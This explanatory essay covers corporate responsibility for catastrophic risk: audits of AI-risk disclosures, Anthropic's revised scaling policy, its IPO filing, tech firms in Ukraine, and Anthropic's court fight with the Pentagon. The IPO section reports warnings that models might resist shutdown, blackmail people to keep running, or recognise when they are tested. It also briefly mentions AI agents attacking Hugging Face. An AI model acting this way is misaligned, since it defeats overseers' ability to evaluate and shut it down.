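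They want the US Congress to set up a commission on the subject and to give companies reasons to take part. One proposal is a nuclear security innovation unit, modelled on the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in 2015 to speed up its use of commercial technology. Another is an accelerator to deliver new tools quickly. A third, "NucWERX", would bring innovative companies together with the national laboratories. Several interviewees also suggested inviting AI companies to war games, where their staff would learn what a conflict could lead to and officials would learn what the companies can do.

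The three proposed bodies would make the government a better customer. That could help a company with a useful sensor to sell, because a small firm may run out of money waiting for a slow buyer. It would do much less to reduce the danger from phone data, since these schemes don't pay companies to collect or sell less of it. Reducing that danger probably requires a law or such payments, and the proposed commission could consider both.

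None of the 32 interviewees was listed as working for an AI developer, so the study can't show whether these incentives would appeal to one. The interviewees include the director of a nuclear weapons laboratory and a venture investor who helped pay for the study. Start-ups and laboratories both stand to gain from the proposals, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

Investors could press companies to reduce nuclear risk, but few do. In *Preventing Nuclear Catastrophe* (2020), David Epstein, who spent nearly two decades as a Wall Street analyst, suggests why this is true even of investors who judge companies by their social and environmental record as well as their profits. These investors can measure a company's carbon emissions or count the women on its board, but they can't easily measure how much a shipping company adds to the chance of nuclear war, and for most companies the connection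 is remote. Governments already regulate much of the nuclear industry, which leaves firms less room to improve voluntarily. Companies that save energy also cut their costs, but the financial benefit of reducing nuclear risk is harder to see, and few projects that reduce that risk offer investors a profit.

Epstein finds this neglect odd because people insure against smaller risks. A 35-year-old American man has about a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, and many men of that age buy life insurance. According to Epstein, many experts think the yearly chance of a nuclear incident with mass casualties is much higher. But the comparison leaves out that the man's family receives the whole benefit of his policy, while an investor who helps prevent a nuclear attack pays the full cost but also protects everyone else's savings.

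Competition also discourages companies from acting. In 2019 a United Nations report found that global banks and insurers were unwittingly helping ships transfer fuel at sea in breach of sanctions. Epstein observes that companies may not be very vigilant unless forced to be, because they could lose business to laxer competitors. He wants companies to disclose how they enforce sanctions and control sensitive exports, and would tie a small part of managers' pay to the results. N Square, a network that looks for new ways to reduce nuclear risk, funded his work. His long list of obstacles is more believable because this funding gave him a reason to make the case for investors sound strong.

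### Which reasons still hold in late 2026

Staff objections are less able to keep firms out of military work than they were in 2018. They didn't stop Google from changing its principles. Employees still pressure developers, but some of that pressure, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, now concerns catastrophic risk.

Slow procurement remains an obstacle, though probably a smaller one for the largest firms, which have the money to wait for a contract. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* lists the Pentagon's bureaucracy among the obstacles to military use of AI, and in 2025 Shaw and colleagues were still asking for faster ways to buy nuclear security technology. Secrecy is harder to remove. A laboratory that works on classified projects can't publish all its results, and many researchers care about publishing.

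Companies that sell abroad still have a reason to keep some distance from any one government, but avoiding Pentagon contracts no longer does much to make an American company look neutral. After Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, foreign customers may reasonably worry that any American supplier would yield to the US government. Chip makers also have less to lose in China now that export controls have closed part of that market to them.

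Legal risks have grown both for companies that refuse the Pentagon's terms and for those that ignore catastrophic risk. The Pentagon punished Anthropic's refusal by labelling it a supply chain risk, while companies that ignore catastrophic risk may break new rules in California or the European Union. However, developers that agree to slow down together may face an antitrust lawsuit, so the law still discourages one of the more ambitious ways to reduce that risk.

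The belief that security is purely the state's job has weakened most among the largest AI developers. Boulanin and colleagues list twelve companies with published safety frameworks, all of which treat misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development, as a priority. They found much less understanding of these risks among students and small companies. They also warn that a company's commitment can change quickly under market or political pressure, as happened with the reversals on military work.

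Of the reasons technology firms kept out of security, the lack of a paying customer has changed least. A developer can sell software that finds flaws in a bank's systems, and the Pentagon can pay for a better sensor. But hardly anyone will pay a company extra for preventing its product from helping someone start a pandemic, or its data from leading an enemy to a missile crew.

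## Audits of what companies disclose and promise

Customers rarely pay for protection against catastrophe, so outsiders can't tell from sales figures which companies provide it. They have to rely mostly on what companies publish. They can check whether a company admits a danger exists and whether it has kept its promises about it.

### What large companies say about AI risk

The broadest check of this kind covers 200 of the world's largest companies. Saeri and colleagues, mostly from the research group MIT FutureTech, searched the companies' public documents for 24 risks from AI. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Even one sentence in an annual report could be enough.

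The sample consisted of the 100 most valuable listed companies in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. In early 2026 the researchers searched each company's website, collected its latest annual report and used AI agents to look for documents they had missed. A language model sorted the 13,999 search results and a person made the final decision on each one, which left 539 documents. Software then extracted passages containing any of 165 search terms, and a language model labelled the risks in each passage. A human reviewer checked the evidence before recording that a company had acknowledged a risk.

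Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. To estimate the figure for the largest 1,000, the researchers let each randomly drawn company stand for nine. The published results imply that about 65 of those 100 companies acknowledged nothing, so the calculation is

silent companies = 32 + 9 × 65 = 617 of 1,000, or 62%

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 54% to 70%, because most of the estimate depends on only 100 companies. Even at the lower end, more than half of the largest 1,000 companies were silent.

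The companies that did acknowledge risks mostly chose familiar ones. The table compares some of their choices with the views of the 272 experts in the Delphi study mentioned earlier. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Among the experts' five most severe |
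|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% | Yes |

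The 35% for weapons and cyberattacks covers a very wide category. A bank that mentions AI-written malware counts the same as a company that mentions biological weapons, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies have thought about mass harm. The 0.9% for racing comes from a single company, counted nine times.

Across all the risks, how severe experts considered a risk was unrelated to how often companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings are identical. The confidence interval, from −0.54 to 0.28, allows for a weak relationship in either direction but rules out a strong positive one.

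Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each additional point on the experts' five-point scale. But even companies in sectors judged extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk because of their role in AI did not appear more likely than others to mention it.

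The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each, more than any other group. Of these, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination but only 2 (15%) acknowledged misalignment, even though all 13 are among the few companies able to prevent it.

This pattern fits the theory that firms attend to losses they will bear themselves. A bank loses money to fraud, while most of the damage from a misaligned system would fall on other people. The pattern also fits the narrow way AI companies long used the term "responsible AI". Regulators and journalists have asked about bias for years, so companies have had more practice writing about it.

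### Why silence is not proof of inaction

Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some precaution against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any such risk, so at least three described precautions without naming a risk. The researchers had hoped to match each precaution to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

The 15% figure for misalignment needs particular care because the study left out model cards, the documents in which developers describe an individual model and how they tested it. That choice was reasonable, since the researchers wanted to know what companies say about their governance as a whole. But a model card is where a developer would report that a model had deceived its testers. The figure is the share of the 13 developers that discussed misalignment in their corporate documents, and more of them may have tested for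 it. The sample is also so small that one more developer discussing misalignment would have raised the figure by almost 8 percentage points.

The sample of listed companies also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot about catastrophic risk, so including them would probably have raised the figures for misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The documents predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some companies may have changed what they say since then.

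Judging whether a passage acknowledges a risk is partly subjective. When two people independently judged the same passages, their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The language model agreed with people more closely, at 0.64 to 0.88. The researchers also emailed companies to invite corrections. Of the 173 that received the email, 16 replied, so most companies have not confirmed that the set of documents is complete.

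Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of MIT FutureTech's other funders are in the sample. The researchers report that no funder influenced the results. The findings are not flattering to large companies. The data and code are public, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the analysis.

The opposite mistake is to treat a company's acknowledgement of a problem as evidence that it has acted. Research on environmental reporting has found that companies sometimes disclose a problem instead of dealing with it. Members of Responsible Care signed up to a long list of good practices but did not cut their pollution any faster.

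Saeri and colleagues want reporting rules that vary with a company's sector and its role in AI. Every large company would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, as well as the risks its sector is especially vulnerable to and those it is responsible for because of its role in AI. A bank that deploys AI, for example, would report on cyberattacks, fraud, and the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Each company would also have to match its precautions to the risks they are meant to reduce.

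The existing international scheme, the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, is less demanding. In its first round, 24 organisations filed reports, which reviewers found vague and hard to compare. A new version in May 2026 has more structured questions, but a company can still complete it without naming any risks it faces. A compulsory list of questions about specific risks would make omissions more informative. For example, if every developer had to answer a question about misalignment, a blank answer would give a regulator reason to ask for more information.

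### Checking developers' promises

In 2023 several AI developers told the White House that they would test their models before release and protect them from theft, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The promise to publish is easy to check, and Boulanin and colleagues listed twelve companies with a published framework. Protection from theft is much harder to judge from outside, because a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. An auditor who relies on public evidence may therefore give the same low score to a careful but secretive company and a careless one.

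A published framework may also be inadequate for the danger it describes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, tries to grade this adequacy in its AI Safety Index. Grey and Segerie reproduce part of the summer 2025 edition, which graded seven developers on how well they were preparing for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grades took into account each company's strategy, its monitoring and control of its systems, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic did best with a D, Google DeepMind received a D−, and the other five failed, including two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, that scored zero.

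These grades are over a year old, and companies have released many new models and policies since then. Each grade also combines several judgements, so small differences between companies mean little. It matters more that no company did better than a D, although several expected to build human-level AI within a decade. The institute has long argued that developers are moving too fast, so it isn't a neutral examiner, but anyone who would grade more generously would need to explain what adequate preparation looks like and which company has it.

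### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic made its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' abilities. Less than three years later, in February 2026, it revised the policy and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

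Anthropic's reason, that such promises don't work unless competitors make them too, has some merit. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and made the promise anyway. By 2026 it had much more revenue to lose by pausing, which may have made the argument more persuasive to the company.

Removing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, because critics can object and customers can take note. But removing promises makes audits less useful. If Anthropic trained a new model without adequate safeguards and without a significant lead, an auditor who compared its conduct with its current policy would find no breach, although the same conduct would have broken the old policy. A fair audit therefore has to include promises that the company has deleted.

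If the law holds companies to whatever framework they publish, it gives them a reason to publish one that promises little. A regulator can avoid this by specifying what every framework must contain. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with no binding rules on models that the company uses only internally.

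### The MisAnthropic Statement

The sharpest criticism of the change came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a very mixed group of signatories, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon also signed, although he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

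Such a broad group is unlikely to be pursuing one faction's agenda, but its members probably have different objections. Someone who wants faster AI development may dislike Anthropic's support for regulation, while Tegmark's institute thinks the company is moving too fast. Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI, also have competing interests. The signatures show how widely people distrust the company, but the charges still have to be judged on their evidence.

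The Center for AI Safety made three charges in its announcement. One is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is true.

Another claim is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The company's filing supports this. Mint reports that Anthropic describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that in September Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the full filing, thezvi concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

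Anthropic could sincerely hold both views. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a company that believes this will see winning the race as part of its safety work. The belief is hard to test, and it also justifies whatever the business needs. Rivals could use the same argument to justify racing against Anthropic.

The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills in California and New York, is harder to assess, because a company can support regulation in general and still try to soften the rules that would bind it. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of AI regulation, and its head, Dario Amodei, lists its support for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, among the things it has done for safety. But it also shared with Congress a draft bill that would override much of state law. According to thezvi, the draft was stronger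 than a competing federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

Amodei had answered many of these complaints in October, in a public reply to Calvin. He pointed to decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological questions aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China, fought the Pentagon over uses of Claude and promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. He accepted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The commentator agrees that Anthropic lost money or influence through these decisions, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

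The decisions Amodei lists deserve weight because they were costly, but they don't replace the promise in the old policy. Delaying Mythos showed that Anthropic will sometimes hold back when it thinks that is right, whereas the old policy was supposed to make it hold back even when its managers don't want to.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing the risks of buying them, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. This gives a prospectus more legal force than a safety framework. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a listing on Nasdaq.

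Anthropic's IPO filing describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public, its filing had 38 pages on risks out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Risks therefore take up about 28% of Anthropic's filing and at most 15% of SpaceX's. Page counts partly reflect how cautious a company's lawyers are, but the two companies do similar work on AI and evidently had a lot of freedom in how fully to describe its dangers.

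Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep running. Models that help to build their successors could pass on faults that are hard to find, and they might improve too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, based on a September draft that Reuters had seen, reports the more basic difficulty that models may recognise when Anthropic is testing them, which the company calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

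Anthropic makes remarkable admissions about its own product, but the law treats them as disclosures of risks to shareholders. The company warns that safety measures may fall behind its models, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, and so "could adversely affect our business". For the same reason, it tells investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could turn the public and governments against the whole industry.

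A filing written for shareholders covers only the small share of a catastrophe's losses that would fall on them. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, the same as the large firm in the earlier worked example, whose owners would bear at most 15% of the loss. The people who would bear the rest can read the prospectus, but securities law gives them no right to information about the danger.

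The wording also makes the danger sound more remote than some of Anthropic's staff believe it is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the main warning applies if people misuse, copy or weaponise AI systems or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. The last condition is fairly likely to be met, since greater autonomy is much of what AI companies are selling. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon's warning, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* compares his comment with Anthropic's Public Benefit Report of October 2026, which lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as its first objective.

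Nobody outside the company has certified these claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Investors can later sue over a false statement, but no government official checks beforehand whether the safeguards work.

### Who decides when mission and profit conflict

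In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that safety research needs a lot of resources, has unclear returns, and competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It gave no figure for safety spending in the draft. Separately, the company said that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and the percentage depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. The percentage would be more useful if every developer published it regularly under the same definition.

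At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it has also signed about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count quoted in the commentary on the full filing. Spread evenly, that is $45–64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Revenue is growing fast and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so the company may well be able to pay. But it needs much of that growth to continue, and a long pause could put that growth at risk. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but customers might move to a rival's newer ones.

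American securities law requires a company to explain who would make such a decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't set how much weight each should have, and the public has little power to enforce it because, as Anthropic has acknowledged, only stockholders can sue a corporation's directors.

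Anthropic has given control to people other than ordinary investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic has warned that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

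This structure makes it hard for outside investors to force Anthropic to put profit first, but it does less to stop the founders from doing so. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and the trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one designed for AI safety. Founders and employees may care more about catastrophe than the average investor, and some have given up money over it. But most of them also own shares, and they all work for the company whose recklessness the trust is supposed to prevent.

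The commentary also finds that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do. Investors who read the filing closely therefore had little reason to fear a costly pause.

The warnings didn't deter investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors may have thought a catastrophe unlikely, but even if they had thought it likely, they would have had little reason to pay less. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worth no less than any other investment, so selling them offers no protection. A share price therefore can't reflect the risk of extinction, though it can reflect the risk of lawsuits, new laws and lost customers.

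## Companies in war and in conflict with their own governments

Published promises are weaker evidence than wartime conduct of how a company will act when a government wants something from it. Since 2022, Microsoft and other cloud firms have helped Ukraine withstand Russian cyberattacks, Elon Musk has refused Ukraine satellite coverage near Crimea, and Anthropic has refused to let the American military use its models for two purposes. Years earlier, Microsoft had tried to get governments to agree on rules for cyber conflict.

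### Microsoft's proposed treaty

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would protect civilians from governments' cyberattacks in peacetime, as the Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect them in wartime. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would also tell software makers about flaws in their products instead of keeping them secret for use as weapons. An independent body would investigate attacks and name the governments behind them.

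The idea about software flaws soon looked sensible. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly exploited for years before telling Microsoft. But the treaty would have required governments to give up weapons and intelligence, while Microsoft would mostly have gained safer products. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Jarnecki and Mott, 2025) reports that the initiative stalled amid diplomatic wrangling. Governments also disagreed among themselves, and United Nations talks on how international law applies to cyberattacks broke down in June 2017.

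Microsoft then turned to other companies. In April 2018 it and 33 others, including Facebook, Cisco and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first signatories. The companies promised to protect all their users, to help users protect themselves, to work together on security, and not to help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent" civilians and businesses. A company could therefore still help attack a target it considered guilty, and the accord had no inspectors or penalties.

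The most favorable official response was the Paris Call, a declaration that France launched in November 2018 with the support of more than 50 countries. Its principles were similar and also unenforceable. The United States joined only in 2021, and Russia and China stayed out.

Companies can decide their own conduct, but only states can make a treaty. Microsoft therefore failed one of the three tests of whether a firm's power matches a state's, which is whether the firm can decide alone. The accord may have discouraged a signatory from helping with an attack, though outsiders probably would not hear of it. Governments kept attacking civilian systems, so the accord probably did not change the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack much.

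Jarnecki and Mott propose giving technology companies a formal place in international bodies, such as observer status at the United Nations or a vote on standards at the International Telecommunication Union. Other members could then hold the companies to account. A vote would raise the conflict of interest described earlier.

### Cloud firms in Ukraine

Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Microsoft detected new malware that was wiping data from Ukrainian computers. It warned the government and, by its own account, updated its antivirus software within three hours to block the attack.

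Ukrainian law had required ministries to keep their data on servers inside the country, where missiles could reach them. Parliament changed the law about a week before the invasion. Microsoft, Amazon and other firms then helped ministries copy their records to data centres abroad. Amazon supplied suitcase-sized storage devices for files that would have taken too long to send over the internet. Microsoft says Russia fired a missile at a government data centre early in the war.

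Microsoft and Amazon gave much of this help for free. In November 2022 Microsoft valued its total support for Ukraine at more than $400 million, though its services presumably cost it less than that to provide. Governments paid for some of the work. Britain, for example, hired private security firms to protect Ukrainian ministries.

The gifts also benefited the companies. Microsoft learned about Russian malware that could threaten its other customers, and the gifts advertised cloud storage to other governments. A company would have less reason to be so generous to a country that attracted less attention.

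Independent analysts give the companies some credit but can't determine how much they deserve. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, concluded in December 2022 that cyber operations had contributed little to Russia's military campaign. He attributed this partly to exceptional defensive work by Ukraine and its partners, and partly to Russia's limited cyber forces and weaknesses in its other institutions. Some security researchers complained that Microsoft's June 2022 report on the cyber war contained too little evidence for anyone to check its claims.

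Microsoft controlled something Ukraine needed, because no other company sees attacks on Windows computers as quickly, though Ukraine could have stored its data with another cloud firm. Microsoft couldn't act entirely alone, since Ukraine's parliament had to change the law before the data could leave the country. The war didn't test whether the company could withstand a government with real power over it, because the US government wanted it to help. Microsoft's position can also give it power over a government it serves. Kris notes that Microsoft later blocked Israeli surveillance in Gaza, which President Trump criticized.

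The help almost certainly reduced harm to Ukrainians. Its effect on catastrophic risk is harder to judge, since backing up a land registry, for example, does not help prevent nuclear war. Private help may even add a little risk by making companies targets. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites used in the war could be legitimate targets for retaliation. If Russia destroyed an American company's satellites, the United States might feel obliged to respond.

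### Starlink and Crimea

The diplomat's warning was aimed at services such as Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites. On the day of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled modems on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days, and Jarnecki and Mott credit Starlink with keeping Ukrainian forces connected almost without interruption. SpaceX donated some of the equipment and service, and governments, notably Poland and the United States, paid for much of the rest. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine.

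In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that it steered through Starlink. The first widely read account, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that *The Washington Post* published a year later, was wrong. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones then lost their connection.

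Musk replied that the area had no coverage to turn off, and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on. Isaacson accepted the correction and explained that he had mistakenly thought Musk made the decision that night, whereas Musk now said that the policy was older, that the Ukrainians hadn't known about it, and that he had only reaffirmed it. The newspaper corrected the excerpt.

Declining to extend a service is much milder than sabotaging an ally's attack in progress, although the drones failed either way. The original accusation may better fit a separate incident. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

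Musk refused the Crimea request because he feared nuclear war. According to Isaacson, the Russian ambassador had told him that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. The fear had some basis, since President Biden said in October 2022 that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. But the ambassador had an obvious interest in frightening Musk, who couldn't check the threat against secret intelligence as a government could. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones a few weeks after Biden's remark and hit the fleet's headquarters there with missiles in September 2023. Russia didn't use nuclear weapons either time.

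Those attacks suggest that the danger was small, but even a small chance of nuclear war matters a great deal. Suppose the attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that would kill 100 million people. Refusing the request would then have saved 100,000 lives on average. But giving in to a nuclear threat may encourage more threats, and if it raised the chance of an equally deadly war later by 1 in 1,000, that would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows either probability, so nobody can say whether Musk's refusal lowered or raised the risk of nuclear war.

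Of the companies' actions in Ukraine, Musk's refusal to activate Starlink in Crimea comes closest to passing all three tests of power. Ukraine had no quick replacement for Starlink, Musk needed nobody's permission to refuse, and a country that depended on the service for its defence could hardly punish him. Kris reports that Jack Reed, an American senator, objected to Musk having such control. But Musk later said that US sanctions kept him from activating Starlink in Crimea without official approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to do so. If that is right, the state-like power he had over Ukraine did not extend to the United States.

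### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's conflict with its own government is much better documented because a judge examined the evidence. Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

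In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

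Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. He made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws.

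### The arguments on each side

The government's basic argument is that the department, not a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do. Lin summarises this argument at the start of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March. Kris adds the familiar objection that companies don't answer to voters, which he applies to Musk as much as to Anthropic.

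Officials also doubted that they could rely on Claude in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that in December 2025 the company's leaders had offered exceptions to the two restrictions only if the department called for permission when the need arose. Such an exception would be of little use against a missile due to land in minutes.

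An Anthropic executive made these doubts worse by asking a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but officials could reasonably wonder what would happen if it objected next time. Writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the general point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product leaves the military unsure whether the product will work when needed.

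Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. Amodei argued that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against such surveillance. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The evidence in court supported Anthropic on the technical questions. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The two restrictions were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means to enforce them. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and argued instead that it might supply a poisoned update.

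Lin found other signs that officials didn't fear sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This is good evidence against a fear of sabotage but weaker evidence against a fear of dependence, since a customer may worry about losing a product because it needs it badly.

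### The court cases

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation she reviewed was based on a law about sabotage by an "adversary", a term she decided didn't describe a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She added that the department was free to buy AI elsewhere.

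Anthropic challenged the other designation in a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges declined to suspend it while they considered the case. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, they accepted that Anthropic would suffer financial losses it could never recover from the government. But they were unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

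On 25 September the court upheld this designation by two votes to one. The law in this case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The company's motive made no difference, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having no reason to doubt its "noble intentions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges also relied on Anthropic's ability, in theory, to influence Claude through updates.

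Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, any of them could be a supply chain risk if the secretary also found that excluding it was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough.

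The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

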